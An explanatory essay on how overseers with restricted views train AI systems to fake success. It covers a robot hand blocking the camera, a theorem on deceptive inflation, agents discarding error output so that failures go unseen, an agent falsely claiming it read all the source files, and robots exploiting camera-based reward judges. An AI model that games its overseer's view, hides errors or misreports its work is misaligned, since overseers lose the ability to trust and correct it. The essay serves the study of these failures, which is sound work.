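# How an Overseer's Restricted View of an Episode Shapes Which Behaviors Get Faked

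## What does an overseer see of an episode, and why does it matter for training?

Developers often train AI systems by having a person or another model rate what the system did, then making highly rated behavior more common. This overseer usually sees only part of what happened, such as one camera angle, a few frames of video, or the last message of a long exchange. Behavior that only looks right in that part can earn the same rating as behavior that is right, and some systems learn to appear successful without achieving the intended outcome.

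In the best-known case, from June 2017, OpenAI researchers working with DeepMind's safety team trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, using the choices of people who watched short clips of its movements. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it. To fix this, the team drew thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easier to estimate. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the OpenAI blog post that announced the method, covers the case in one sentence and a short animation. It doesn't report how many training runs ended this way or how often people were fooled, and it doesn't mention a second camera.

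Several later publications retell the story without adding data. An essay by DeepMind (2020) describes an agent hovering between camera and object. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits the experiment to Krakovna and colleagues (2020), although Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray wrote the original 2017 post. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) changes the object to a ball, which the hand blocks from view. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the original post and attributes the failure to the single perspective. The case shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often.

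### Learning from comparisons

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the first state to the last. The state is everything true of the environment at a given moment, whether or not anyone can see it. For the hand, that includes the three-dimensional positions of the object and every finger. A policy is the trained system's rule for choosing its next action. Reinforcement learning gives each step a number, called the reward, and adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the total reward over an episode.

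In a video game the program can supply the reward. For many tasks nobody has a satisfactory formula, so developers turn to an overseer: the person or automated system whose judgment becomes the training signal. The usual way to do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the research paper behind the blog post, ran three processes side by side:

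1. The policy acts in the environment, and reinforcement learning adjusts it toward higher predicted reward.
2. The software picks pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and a person marks the better one, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". Pairs that the person cannot compare drop out of the data.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. Its predictions supply the reward in the first process.

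About 900 human choices were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. DeepMind's companion post, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), says a person has to review only around 0.1% of the behavior. For the rest, the policy learns from the reward model's estimate of what a person would have preferred.

A logistic formula connects choices to rewards. Let R₁ and R₂ be the predicted rewards summed over the two clips. Then

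P(the person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its predictions to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten is random, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs. That assumption accounts for scattered mistakes, but not for a mistake that every evaluator makes in the same direction, as seems to have happened in the grasping task.

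The hand probably got there as follows, though OpenAI's post does not describe the intermediate steps. The policy starts with random movements, and a few clips happen to show the hand in front of the object. Evaluators prefer these to clips where the hand is elsewhere. The reward model then predicts a higher reward for that position, reinforcement learning sends the hand there more often, and evaluators confirm the preference in new comparisons. Nothing in this loop checks whether the fingers touched the object.

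### Views and what they leave out

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) provides notation for this. An episode ξ has a true return G(ξ), which is its value by the overseer's real goals. An observation function O gives the overseer's view, O(ξ), which is the part of the episode that reaches the overseer. The overseer uses this view to form a belief about what may have happened. The observed return, G_obs(ξ), is the expected value under that belief.

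An overseer who saw everything would choose between two episodes by the logistic formula with G in place of R, while one with a restricted view uses G_obs instead. Standard RLHF treats the restricted overseer's choices as if they were based on the whole episode. Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the resulting policy inflates its apparent performance, gives up some true return to make a good impression, or both.

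If two episodes produce the same view, no overseer can tell them apart from that view. *trajectory-judge* (2026) demonstrates this by planting faults in correct agent runs and showing a 14-billion-parameter language model only the user's request and the final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge's input was identical for the faulty runs and their clean originals. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, and flagged the originals at exactly the same rates, which means it could not detect these faults at all.

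The views that developers commonly use differ in what they leave out:

| View | What reaches the overseer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Single camera | Video from one angle | Exact depth; anything behind another object; forces |
| Sampled frames | A handful of stills from the video | Events between the stills |
| Final screenshot | The last screen, or the last few | Earlier steps; files and windows not on display |
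| Final answer | The result alone | How the system reached it |
| Final report | The agent's closing message about its work | Whatever the message omits or misstates |
| Summary | A condensed account of the episode | Whatever the summarizer dropped or got wrong |
| Transcript | All messages, tool calls and tool results | Changes in the environment that no tool result displays |
| State readout | Stored values at the end, such as a database | The route taken; what the agent told people |

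The standard versions of the robot tasks that the 2017 researchers used penalize large torques at the joints. A person watching a clip cannot see torque, so the researchers removed the penalty. Changing the goal to match what the overseer can see is a legitimate solution when the task can do without the hidden quantity, but it fails when that quantity is the point of the task.

Automated overseers also see only part of an episode. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied Robometer, a robot reward model that receives eight frames of an execution, and LIV, a model that scores only the final frame. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave its judges the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, on runs of up to a hundred steps. In *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one component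 condenses each step into a few lines of text, and another reads the resulting timeline and may ask questions about single screenshots for up to eight rounds. Those questions can recover a detail that the summary dropped, but only if something in the timeline prompts the judge to ask.

Unlike a camera image, a final report is written by the policy itself. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security audit in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 told the user that it had read the full source code. The transcript shows that it never opened 59 of the 100 files, including three of the four that contained planted defects. It reported none of the planted defects. Lang and colleagues' theory doesn't cover this situation, because it assumes that observations depend on the state of the environment and not directly on what the agent does. When the agent writes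 what the overseer sees, it has one more way to raise G_obs without changing G.

Even an overseer who reads the transcript can be misled. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an office agent asked to switch off a user's email auto-reply. The agent picked the right account and called the right tool, the call returned no error, and the agent quoted the returned record as proof of success. But it had passed the text string "False" where the system needed the logical value False. Software of this kind treats any non-empty string as true, so the auto-reply stayed on. A very alert reader might have noticed the data type in the raw call, but Liu and colleagues caught the error with a type-sensitive check of the final database.

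It is tempting to conclude that a readout of the state beats every other view. It has gaps of its own:

- In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of office-style tasks, 12.8% of the runs that counted as successful had side effects that the user had not authorized.
- *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined customer-service runs with a perfect score for final database state and final communication. In 128 of 140 runs by Claude models, the agent had broken a rule against sending the user text and calling a tool in the same message. This is a minor offence, but the score was blind to it.
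- The evaluators behind *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compare the final database with a correct one in all 507 of their cases and still need separate checks, because no database field records whether the agent disclosed a hotel's confidential classification to a customer.

So the views can't be ranked from least to most complete. A transcript can show a forbidden disclosure that the database doesn't record, and the database can show that a value was stored wrongly even when the transcript looks fine.

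### Missing evidence, misread evidence, too little time

A restricted view is only one reason for a wrong judgment. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* distinguishes cases where the examples shown to people lack the necessary information, cases where people make mistakes because they lack time, attention or care, and cases where they judge badly even with perfect information and plenty of time. Each calls for a different fix, so adding a camera won't help an overseer who misreads the footage from the existing one.

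The wrong-drawer executions in *CriticHack* are a clean example of misreading. The instruction named the middle drawer, the robot opened the upper one, and the frames showed it doing so. Robometer scored one such execution as highly as a correct one. Sun and colleagues found something similar with computer-using agents. Changing which screenshots the judges saw flipped 5–7% of verdicts, while removing the agent's written reasoning and actions flipped 22.7%. The judges were leaning on the agent's account much more than on the screen, and accepting an unfinished task made up two-thirds of their errors. (Some of those failures may have left no trace in the last five screenshots, so that share probably mixes misreading with missing evidence.)

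Giving a judge more evidence can even make its verdicts worse. Wan and colleagues always included the decisive screenshot in the judge's input, and found that verdicts got worse as they added more screenshots from the same run. Meaningless images of the same length did not cause the same decline, which suggests that the problem was competition from plausible but irrelevant material rather than the amount of input.

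Lack of time can also restrict an overseer's view. The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments took three to five seconds per comparison, which is reasonable for judging a hopping robot but far too short for a software log of several thousand lines. An overseer who has time to read only a tenth of a log in effect sees only that tenth. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* treats limits on time and attention as a possible source of "effective partial observability". More time does not always help. The paper cites Saunders and colleagues (2022), whose evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries despite having unlimited time to check them.

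The sources disagree about which of these explains the robot hand. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* classifies it as a case of missing information, while Lang and colleagues write that the evaluators "misinterpreted" the movement. The repair fits either explanation, since white lines can add depth information to an image or make the information already there easier to use. The "can't tell" button was not a safeguard, because it helps only an overseer who realizes that the view is inadequate, and a hand that seems to be holding an object gives no reason for doubt.

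### What counts as faking

A policy fakes an outcome when it does not produce that outcome but still gets the score for it, based on what the overseer sees. We can check both the score and the outcome, and the definition assumes nothing about what the policy wants or understands. The hand and the robot at the wrong drawer both fit this definition, even though the robot hid nothing.

Writers on AI deception disagree about whether it requires intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* defines deception as an intentional act aimed at materially distorting a user's understanding, preferences or behavior. It would be hard to show that a network that began with random movements has such an aim, and training doesn't require one. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, use a weaker definition: the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth.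 A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), takes its formal definition from signaling theory in animal research, where a signal can count as deceptive even if the animal has no plan. Faking is broader than any of these definitions, because an automated overseer can give the wrong score even if it has no beliefs to falsify.

Showing that a success was faked requires evidence from outside the training view, such as the simulator's record of which drawer moved or the list of files an agent opened. This is because a successful fake and a real success earn the same score within the training view.

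## What does training reward when feedback rests on a partial view?

A fake and a real success that look the same to the overseer get the same score, which depends on what the overseer believes about episodes that look that way. Lang and colleagues build their theory on this belief, which they write as B(ξ′ | o), the probability that the overseer assigns to episode ξ′ after seeing the view o. The probabilities must add up to 1, but the overseer may have reached them by careful inference, habit or wishful thinking.

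The observed return of an episode is the average value of everything the overseer thinks may have happened, weighted by how likely each possibility seems:

G_obs(ξ) = Σ B(ξ′ | O(ξ)) × G(ξ′), summed over all episodes ξ′

Suppose a real grasp by the robot hand is worth 10 and an empty hand is worth 0. On camera, a grasp looks exactly like a hand hovering in front of the object, and the overseer is 90% sure that the image shows a grasp. Both episodes then have an observed return of 9, so the overseer undervalues the real grasp by 1 and overvalues the hover by 9.

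### Why standard RLHF maximizes J_obs

The overseer chooses by the logistic formula, applied to the difference in observed returns multiplied by a factor β, which is larger for an overseer who picks the better-looking episode more consistently. Standard RLHF in effect runs this formula backwards. It uses many comparisons to estimate P, the probability of preferring one episode to another, and then calculates the difference between their returns as ln(P / (1 − P)) / β. It treats the result as a difference in G, but the result is a difference in G_obs. Comparing every episode with one fixed reference episode gives G_obs for all of them, up to an unknown constant that does not affect which policy scores highest.

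Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy toward the highest J_obs, although the developers wanted the highest J. J averages the true value G over the episodes that happen, and J_obs averages it over the episodes the overseer believes happened. So J_obs reflects the overseer's values accurately, and any error in it comes from the overseer's beliefs about what happened.

The problem would be different if the learning system, rather than the overseer, could not see the full state. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) analyze a learner that must infer the hidden state with an imperfect model. The damage in that case comes from estimation errors that shrink as the model gets more accurate.

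### Overestimation and underestimation

For a single episode, the overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and the underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Each error is zero when there is no such excess. Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are the averages of these errors over the episodes that a policy π produces.

Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two failures, each by comparing π with a reference policy. In their theorem, the reference policy is one with the highest true return.

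- **Deceptive inflation:** Ē⁺ is higher under π than under the reference policy, and so is J_obs.
- **Overjustification:** Ē⁻ is lower under π than under the reference policy, and so is J.

Less underestimation is normally good, and it becomes a failure only when the policy gives up true return to get it. The paper's example is a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an advisor and spends all of it going through last week's work in detail. The advisor is better informed, but this is a poor use of the hour because it leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

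### The theorem and its proof

Let π* be a policy that is best by J, and let π_obs be a policy that is best by J_obs but not by J. By the theorem, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*. The overseer's average error about a policy π is Δ(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

1. π_obs has the highest J_obs, so J_obs(π_obs) ≥ J_obs(π*).
2. Replace each J_obs with J + Δ and rearrange: Δ(π_obs) − Δ(π*) ≥ J(π*) − J(π_obs). The right-hand side is above zero, because π_obs is not best by J.
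3. In every episode G_obs − G equals E⁺ − E⁻, so Δ = Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ for every policy. Moving from π* to π_obs therefore raises Ē⁺, lowers Ē⁻ or does both.

Deceptive inflation is a rise in Ē⁺ together with a higher J_obs, and overjustification is a fall in Ē⁻ together with a lower J. The theorem assumes there is no exact tie in J_obs, because a tie would not meet the definition of deceptive inflation. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates Lang and colleagues' result as the inequality in step 2, in which the gain in evaluation error is at least as large as the loss in true return.

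The inequality also limits how much true return can be lost in training. If the overseer's average error about a policy never exceeds ε in either direction, training can reduce true return by at most 2ε. Harm comes only from errors that differ between policies, because overrating every policy by the same amount cancels out when they are compared.

Real training rarely reaches the best possible policy, but the argument also applies to any two checkpoints, which are versions of a policy saved at different points in training. If the later checkpoint gets a higher score from the overseer but a lower true return, then by the same algebra it inflates, overjustifies or both relative to the earlier one. Anyone who can measure true return on a sample of episodes can check for this.

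Whether the overseer overrates the final policy does not show whether training found the best one. Lang and colleagues give an example with four actions, in which the best action looks exactly like a disastrous one. The overseer can't tell them apart and rates both low, so training settles on a mediocre action, which the overseer underrates because it looks like a slightly worse one. In another of their examples, training finds the best action even though the overseer overrates it.

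### Hidden error messages

In the main worked example, an agent installs software by typing commands, and the overseer reads a log of the output. Installing the Nvidia drivers gives a reward of 1. The agent can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards, which adds 10 if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. It can also add an instruction, 2>/dev/null, that discards error messages. The overseer dislikes hidden failures, so each one subtracts a further r.

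A successful installation appears in the log either way. A hidden failure leaves a log with nothing but the drivers' success message, and an agent that stopped after the drivers would leave exactly the same log. Let p_H be the overseer's suspicion, the probability that such a log conceals a failure. The overseer then values the log at 1 − p_H(5 + r), while an openly logged failure has a total value of −4. Hiding pays when

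1 − p_H(5 + r) > −4, which is the same as p_H < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1 the threshold is 83%, so an overseer who thinks there is a 70% chance that a quiet log hides a failure will still train the agent to hide failures. The threshold falls as the overseer's dislike of concealment grows, to 50% at r = 5 and 20% at r = 20. It doesn't depend on the chance that the installation works.

The table applies the paper's formulas to two settings, both with r = 1.

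| Policy | True return, 50% success | Observed return, 50% suspicion | True return, 10% success | Observed return, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

When the installation works half the time and suspicion is 50%, training selects the policy that hides errors, which is a case of deceptive inflation. The policy's observed return is 1.5 too high, and its true return is 0.5 lower than with honest logging.

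Hiding the failed installation earns the policy −2 instead of −4, while a successful installation would earn 11. The policy makes it look as if it never tried, so deceptive inflation is broader than passing off a failure as a success.

Making the overseer more suspicious works when the installation has a 50% chance of success, but not when it has a 10% chance. In the 10% case, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but stopping always leaves a quiet log, which a suspicious overseer marks down. Training therefore leads to overjustification, in which the agent openly attempts an installation that will probably fail, because the overseer can then at least see that it hid nothing. This lowers true return by 3.5. Lang and colleagues show that whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, no level of suspicion leads standard RLHF to the right policy. Hiding errors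 always looks better than stopping, since it produces the quiet log only when the installation fails.

### Verbose logging

Their other example reverses the logging. The agent has installed Python and can also install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the log records only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as not trying. The agent can instead ask for verbose output, which proves success but produces a long printout that the overseer would rather not see.

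Counting from the point where Python is in place, success is worth 5, failure −1, and verbose success 5 − r. Let p_D be the overseer's trust, the probability that a quiet log means a successful installation. With a 50% chance of success and r = 1, the averages are:

| Policy | True return | Observed return, 10% trust | Observed return, 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't install NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
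| Install with default logging | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Default logging is the best policy, but training doesn't select it at any level of trust. Doing nothing always produces the same quiet log, with no risk of a visible failure. If p is the chance of success, training selects doing nothing when trust is above (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5, which is 30% here, and verbose logging when trust is below that.

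At 10% trust, the agent gives up 0.5 of true return to prove that it did the work, which is overjustification. At 90% trust, it does no work and receives 4.5. The idle policy gets the score of the intended outcome without producing it, because the overseer gives the same rating to a real installation with a quiet log. The 90% case meets both definitions, because the overseer would have slightly underrated the honest policy but doesn't underrate the idle one.

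Lang and colleagues checked both thresholds by simulation. They used a synthetic overseer whose choice probabilities followed the theory exactly, fitted a reward to its choices over 28 pairs of episodes, and computed the best policy for that reward. They held the chance of success at 50% and varied the penalty r and the overseer's belief. In the CUDA example, the learned policy switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, the results matched the formula except in four cases, where the agent installed verbosely although the formula predicted it would skip the installation.

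These runs confirm the algebra and show that an ordinary fitting procedure finds the predicted policies. They provide no evidence about how people judge logs, because they used no human judgments.

### Which assumptions matter

In the proof, the claim that standard RLHF maximizes J_obs requires more assumptions than the accounting in steps 2 and 3, which requires almost none.

The theorem assumes that an episode always produces the same view. Suppose instead that the overseer sees a few randomly drawn frames, which make an episode look worth 4 half the time and 0 the other half. Its average observed return is 2. With β = 1, the overseer prefers this episode to one that always looks worth 0 in 98% of comparisons when it looks worth 4 and in 50% when it looks worth 0, or 74% overall. RLHF converts that 74% into a return difference of about 1.05 instead of 2, so it learns something other than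 G_obs. The theorem therefore no longer identifies what training maximizes, though this doesn't make random views safe.

In the original model, the overseer's view depends only on the state, which excludes reports written by the agent. Li and colleagues let the view depend on the agent's actions as well, and the inequality still holds because its proof doesn't depend on where the view comes from.

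People don't actually choose by the logistic formula, as Lang and colleagues acknowledge. They call it an optimistic assumption and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. They also show that a cleverer way of choosing can't always help. In their example, an agent picks action a, b or c, each named for the state it normally leads to. Action c is the best choice, but it occasionally ends in state a. States b and c look identical, so training has to give them the same reward. If that reward is higher than the reward for state a, training favors action b, because b never ends in state a, and if it is lower, training favors action a. No pattern of preferences can do better for action c than a tie.

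I find this the most persuasive negative result in the paper, because it needs no theory of how the overseer thinks.

**Beliefs about whole episodes.** Nobody assigns probabilities to every possible course of a software session. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace these probabilities with beliefs about features, such as how correct a proof is. Standard RLHF still learns the observed return in their version, which also covers an overseer who sees everything and lacks the skill to judge it. (Whether a learner that knows the overseer's beliefs can work back to G is a separate problem.)

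*RLHS* (2025) objects that the original model leaves out what happens to the user after the episode. A hidden error that ruins the user's work the next week lowers G only if G includes that later harm.

Changing the training algorithm doesn't remove the problem either. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and fits the policy directly to the overseer's comparisons. Lang and colleagues draw on Hejna and Sadigh (2023), who showed that DPO and related methods converge on a policy that maximizes the implicit reward that best matches the comparisons. When the comparisons come from partial views, that reward is again G_obs. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) use economic theory to reach the related conclusion that an optimized agent puts too little effort into aspects of quality that the evaluation doesn't cover, whatever the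 training method.

### An overseer who knows the policy

A partial view does no harm if the overseer knows the policy exactly, understands the environment, and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. J_obs then equals J, because although the overseer may misjudge single episodes, the overestimates and underestimates cancel on average. Such an overseer could calculate the policy's average return without observing any episodes.

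In the CUDA example, if an agent always tries the installation and hides errors, a drivers-only log means the installation failed. An overseer who knows this has a suspicion of 100% and values the log at −5 (with r = 1). At a 50% chance of success, the hiding policy then gets its true average of 3, below the 3.5 for honest logging. The 83% threshold exists only because the theory holds the overseer's belief fixed while the policy changes.

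An overseer who reasons carefully can still reward the wrong behavior if they don't know the agent's policy. Lang and colleagues describe a Bayesian overseer who has only a prior guess about what the agent tends to do. Some episodes start, by chance, in a very bad state that looks the same as a good one. The agent can pass through the good state and collect its reward, but the extra step reveals the bad start. Training can favor skipping that step, so the agent gives up real value to hide bad luck.

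*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves that an overseer who knows the environment, the initial policy and the rule that updates it could in principle keep track of the policy as it trains. No person could do the necessary calculation for a large neural network. An ordinary reward model would also be an obstacle, because it gives an episode one score, whereas this overseer would score the same log differently depending on which policy produced it.

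### When hiding helps the human

In the examples so far, agents hide things because training gave them the wrong target. Emmons and colleagues ask whether an assistant with the right target would ever do the same. They study assistance games, in which a human and an AI assistant receive the same reward but only the human knows the reward function. Each may see only part of the state.

An action interferes with observation if another available action would have had the same effect on the environment and earned the same immediate reward, but given the human a more informative view. One view is more informative than another if you could produce the second by deleting or scrambling parts of the first, but couldn't produce the first from the second that way.

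In a simple installation task, sharing the human's goal removes the assistant's incentive to hide errors. Logging is off, and the assistant can turn it on before trying to install CUDA, which works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment that gives both a payoff of 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment yields −0.5 on average, so the human does better by skipping it, and both receive 0. With a log, the human runs it only after a successful installation, and the average payoff is 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, which exposes its own failures. Unlike in RLHF, the human uses the log to make a decision, and the assistant's payoff depends on how that decision turns out.

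Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to interfere unless it has private information. In their example, the human asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant can see which ones are compatible with the other installed software. The assistant can't send a message, but it can remove entries from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions, so that whichever version the human picks will work.

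When an assistant deletes incompatible versions from a list, each deletion taken alone removes information. But a human who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, because every remaining version is compatible. If interference is defined by comparing whole policies rather than single deletions, some optimal pair of human and assistant policies always avoids it. The assistant also wouldn't need to delete anything if it could communicate with the human without effort or error, but real messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them. An automated check that flags all suppressed output would flag this helpful filter along with the hidden CUDA error.

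In a less excusable example, a human is choosing between two computers on a cluster, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant makes one appear to specialize in graphics processors to learn which kind the human prefers for later jobs. This gives the human a false picture of the choice, and knowing the assistant's policy doesn't make the false label informative. The assistant gains from this only because the human picks whatever looks best at the moment. If the two can exchange messages freely, the assistant can ask which kind the human prefers.

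Human error is another reason to withhold information. Suppose that one of two command settings is worth 0 and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual page gives the exact values, while a short summary shows only which setting is better, so its reader expects that setting to be worth 4 on average. If the human chooses by the logistic formula with β = 1, the average value obtained is about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The manual does worse because, when the better setting is worth only 1, its reader picks the other one 27% of the time, despite having seen both values. This result depends heavily on the formula, and real readers may not err this way.

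In a simulation that measures the trade-off, a human chooses among five products, each worth the sum of two random attributes. The human sees one attribute of every product, the assistant sees the other attribute of some of them, and the assistant can blank out products before the human chooses. When the human chooses almost at random, the assistant does best by blanking four of the five, effectively making the choice itself. When the human is more reliable, blanking too many products destroys information that the human would have used well. The best number of products to blank rises with the number of attributes the assistant can see. When it sees none, each product it blanks lowers the average payoff.

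## What do robots learn when a camera supplies the reward?

In much current robotics work, the overseer is a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text and outputs text. It scores camera frames against an instruction such as "close the drawer", and the score becomes the reward. Faking is easier to measure here than with the 2017 robot hand, because researchers can compare the score with a simulator's record of what happened.

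### How a judge turns frames into a reward

The simplest judge is a success detector. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) uses an off-the-shelf model that sees five frames spread evenly over the episode and which answers 1 if the task is complete and 0 if not. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge that receives the whole video and grades it from 1 (no visible change toward the goal) to 5 (every requirement met).

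A judge can also score every step. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, built one that receives the instruction, the first frame, the most recent frames and its own previous estimate. It writes a short explanation of what has changed and then estimates progress, p, on a scale from −100 to 100. The reward at step t is

r_t = ψ × clip(p_t, −c, c)

where clip cuts off values beyond ±c and ψ sets the scale.

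Because the policy receives this reward at every step, holding a pose that looks promising can earn more than finishing the task. Suppose an episode has 20 steps, ψ is 1 and no score is large enough for clipping to matter. A gripper that hovers beside an object from step 5 onward, and is mistakenly scored 60 at each of those steps, receives 16 × 60 = 960. A gripper that scores 20 at each of 15 steps of careful work and 100 at each of the last five receives 15 × 20 + 5 × 100 = 800.

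In Schroeder and colleagues' real-robot experiments, one process carries out an action every second, another scores the recorded episodes with the judge, and a third updates the policy from those episodes and their predicted rewards. The researchers measure whether the drawer closed, but they don't give that measurement to the policy or the judge.

Judges differ a good deal in accuracy. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so Lee and colleagues made artificial failures by pairing successful videos with the wrong instruction and by cutting videos short. On three simulated tasks, they found that judges with smaller average errors trained better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. But a judge with a small average error can still make serious errors. Luo and colleagues found that training against Robometer or RoboReward made a robot act on the wrong object more often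 even as its success rate rose.

Researchers also disagree about whether to ask a judge for a progress score or a yes-or-no answer. Lee and colleagues got better policies from learned progress scores than from learned yes-or-no scores. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that yes-or-no questions work better because vision-language models are better at answering questions than at estimating precise quantities. Their system outperformed several progress-scoring judges, but it also rewards the policy for resembling a generated video of success, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the question type.

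### Forty tasks with no other reward

Schroeder and colleagues tested their judge, SOLE-R1, on 40 manipulation tasks in four simulators and on real robot arms. Each policy started with random actions and learned from predicted reward alone, without demonstrations, true rewards or tuning for the task.

Policies reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1 as the judge, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. Robometer, RoboReward and other judges that give scores without written reasoning produced almost no success outside the Meta-World simulator. An episode counted as a success if the robot met the goal at any moment, so briefly lifting a can was enough. The simulated results average three training runs per task, while each real-robot result comes from one run.

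SOLE-R1 is a fine-tuned version of the open model Qwen3-VL-8B and is far smaller than the commercial models it beat. Much of its training data shows robots doing badly. In simulation, Schroeder and colleagues inserted random actions into expert demonstrations and used the positions of the gripper and object to calculate how much progress remained. They didn't have these positions for real videos, so they played sections backwards to make the robot appear to undo its work.

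### Perceived and true success

A success rate can be low because the judge rewarded the wrong behavior or because it gave too little guidance. To tell which, Schroeder and colleagues compared two numbers for each task. Perceived success is the highest progress score in an episode, averaged over episodes. True success is the same average for the real reward, which the policy never receives.

A failure counts as reward hacking when perceived success is high and true success is low, and as signal-limited when both are low. In a signal-limited failure, the judge correctly scores the attempt as a failure, but its scores are too flat or noisy for the policy to improve. Policies trained with GPT-5 and Gemini failed mostly by reward hacking, while those trained with SOLE-R1 failed mostly because the signal was weak. In these weak-signal failures, a typical robot hovered near the object or tapped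 a handle repeatedly, and its score stayed low throughout.

Because this comparison uses the highest score in each episode, a few isolated mistakes by the judge can make perceived success look high. If each frame had a 5% chance of being wrongly marked complete, 64% of failed 20-frame episodes would contain at least one such frame. Some of the apparent hacking could then come from the judge's errors rather than from anything the policy learned. Schroeder and colleagues describe the trained policies as reliably producing high scores, which points to learning, but perceived success for the untrained policies would be a useful baseline.

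### What the judges got wrong

Schroeder and colleagues also reviewed 100 episodes by hand and assigned each failure a main cause:

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Object's state unclear in an incomplete view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Relied on the scene looking close to the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
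| Hallucinated success | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

The 100 episodes cover all the judges together, so differences of a few points mean little.

Typical missed events are a switch flip that barely changes the image and a button press that falls between two of the judge's frames. The score stays flat although the robot has made progress. Unclear states arise in cluttered scenes, for example when only one camera angle would show whether the gripper has grasped an object. SOLE-R1 tends to give low scores in these cases, which makes them hard to exploit but also withholds reward from near misses that the policy could learn from.

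In both errors, SOLE-R1 mainly gives scores that are too low. In looks-close errors, the scores are too high. For example, a gripper near a handle earns partial credit even though the handle has not moved. SOLE-R1 usually keeps these scores moderate, so a policy may waste time in such positions without ever getting the score of a finished task.

The commercial models gave far more confident false scores, and hallucinated success was their most common error. Schroeder and colleagues describe this as inferring success when the observations contradict it, and their examples include a judge that interpreted occlusion as lifting. But an image in which the gripper hides the object leaves open whether a lift happened rather than contradicting it, so this category seems to include both misread and missing evidence.

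### Teaching the judge what failure looks like

To find out what made SOLE-R1 harder to fool, Schroeder and colleagues removed parts of its training and repeated the robot experiments. One version learned about progress only from expert videos, with some sections still reversed, and reward hacking increased substantially. Policies got high scores by hovering near a target, lining up with it or hiding a failure from view.

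A judge trained this way has had few examples of a gripper that reaches a handle but never pulls it. Random mistakes in the training videos supply such examples, but reversed expert videos don't, because they show the same competent movements backward. Lee and colleagues' artificial failures may also lack such examples, since they too start from successful videos.

The cameras stayed the same in this experiment, so the change in hacking came from how the judge interpreted the images. The images may still not have contained enough evidence for a correct verdict, because seeing more failures can make a judge more suspicious of an ambiguous frame without making the frame clearer.

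Removing SOLE-R1's general training in spatial reasoning also increased hacking, and a partly hidden object could more easily be mistaken for a grasped one. Removing the written explanations instead made the scores flatter and noisier, and more policies failed for lack of guidance.

### Which cameras the judges used

SOLE-R1 received images from an external camera and a camera on the robot's wrist, while GPT-5 and Gemini received only the external view. On the real robots, the external camera looked over the robot's shoulder, and GPT-5 and Gemini scored 10 frames per episode while SOLE-R1 scored all 20.

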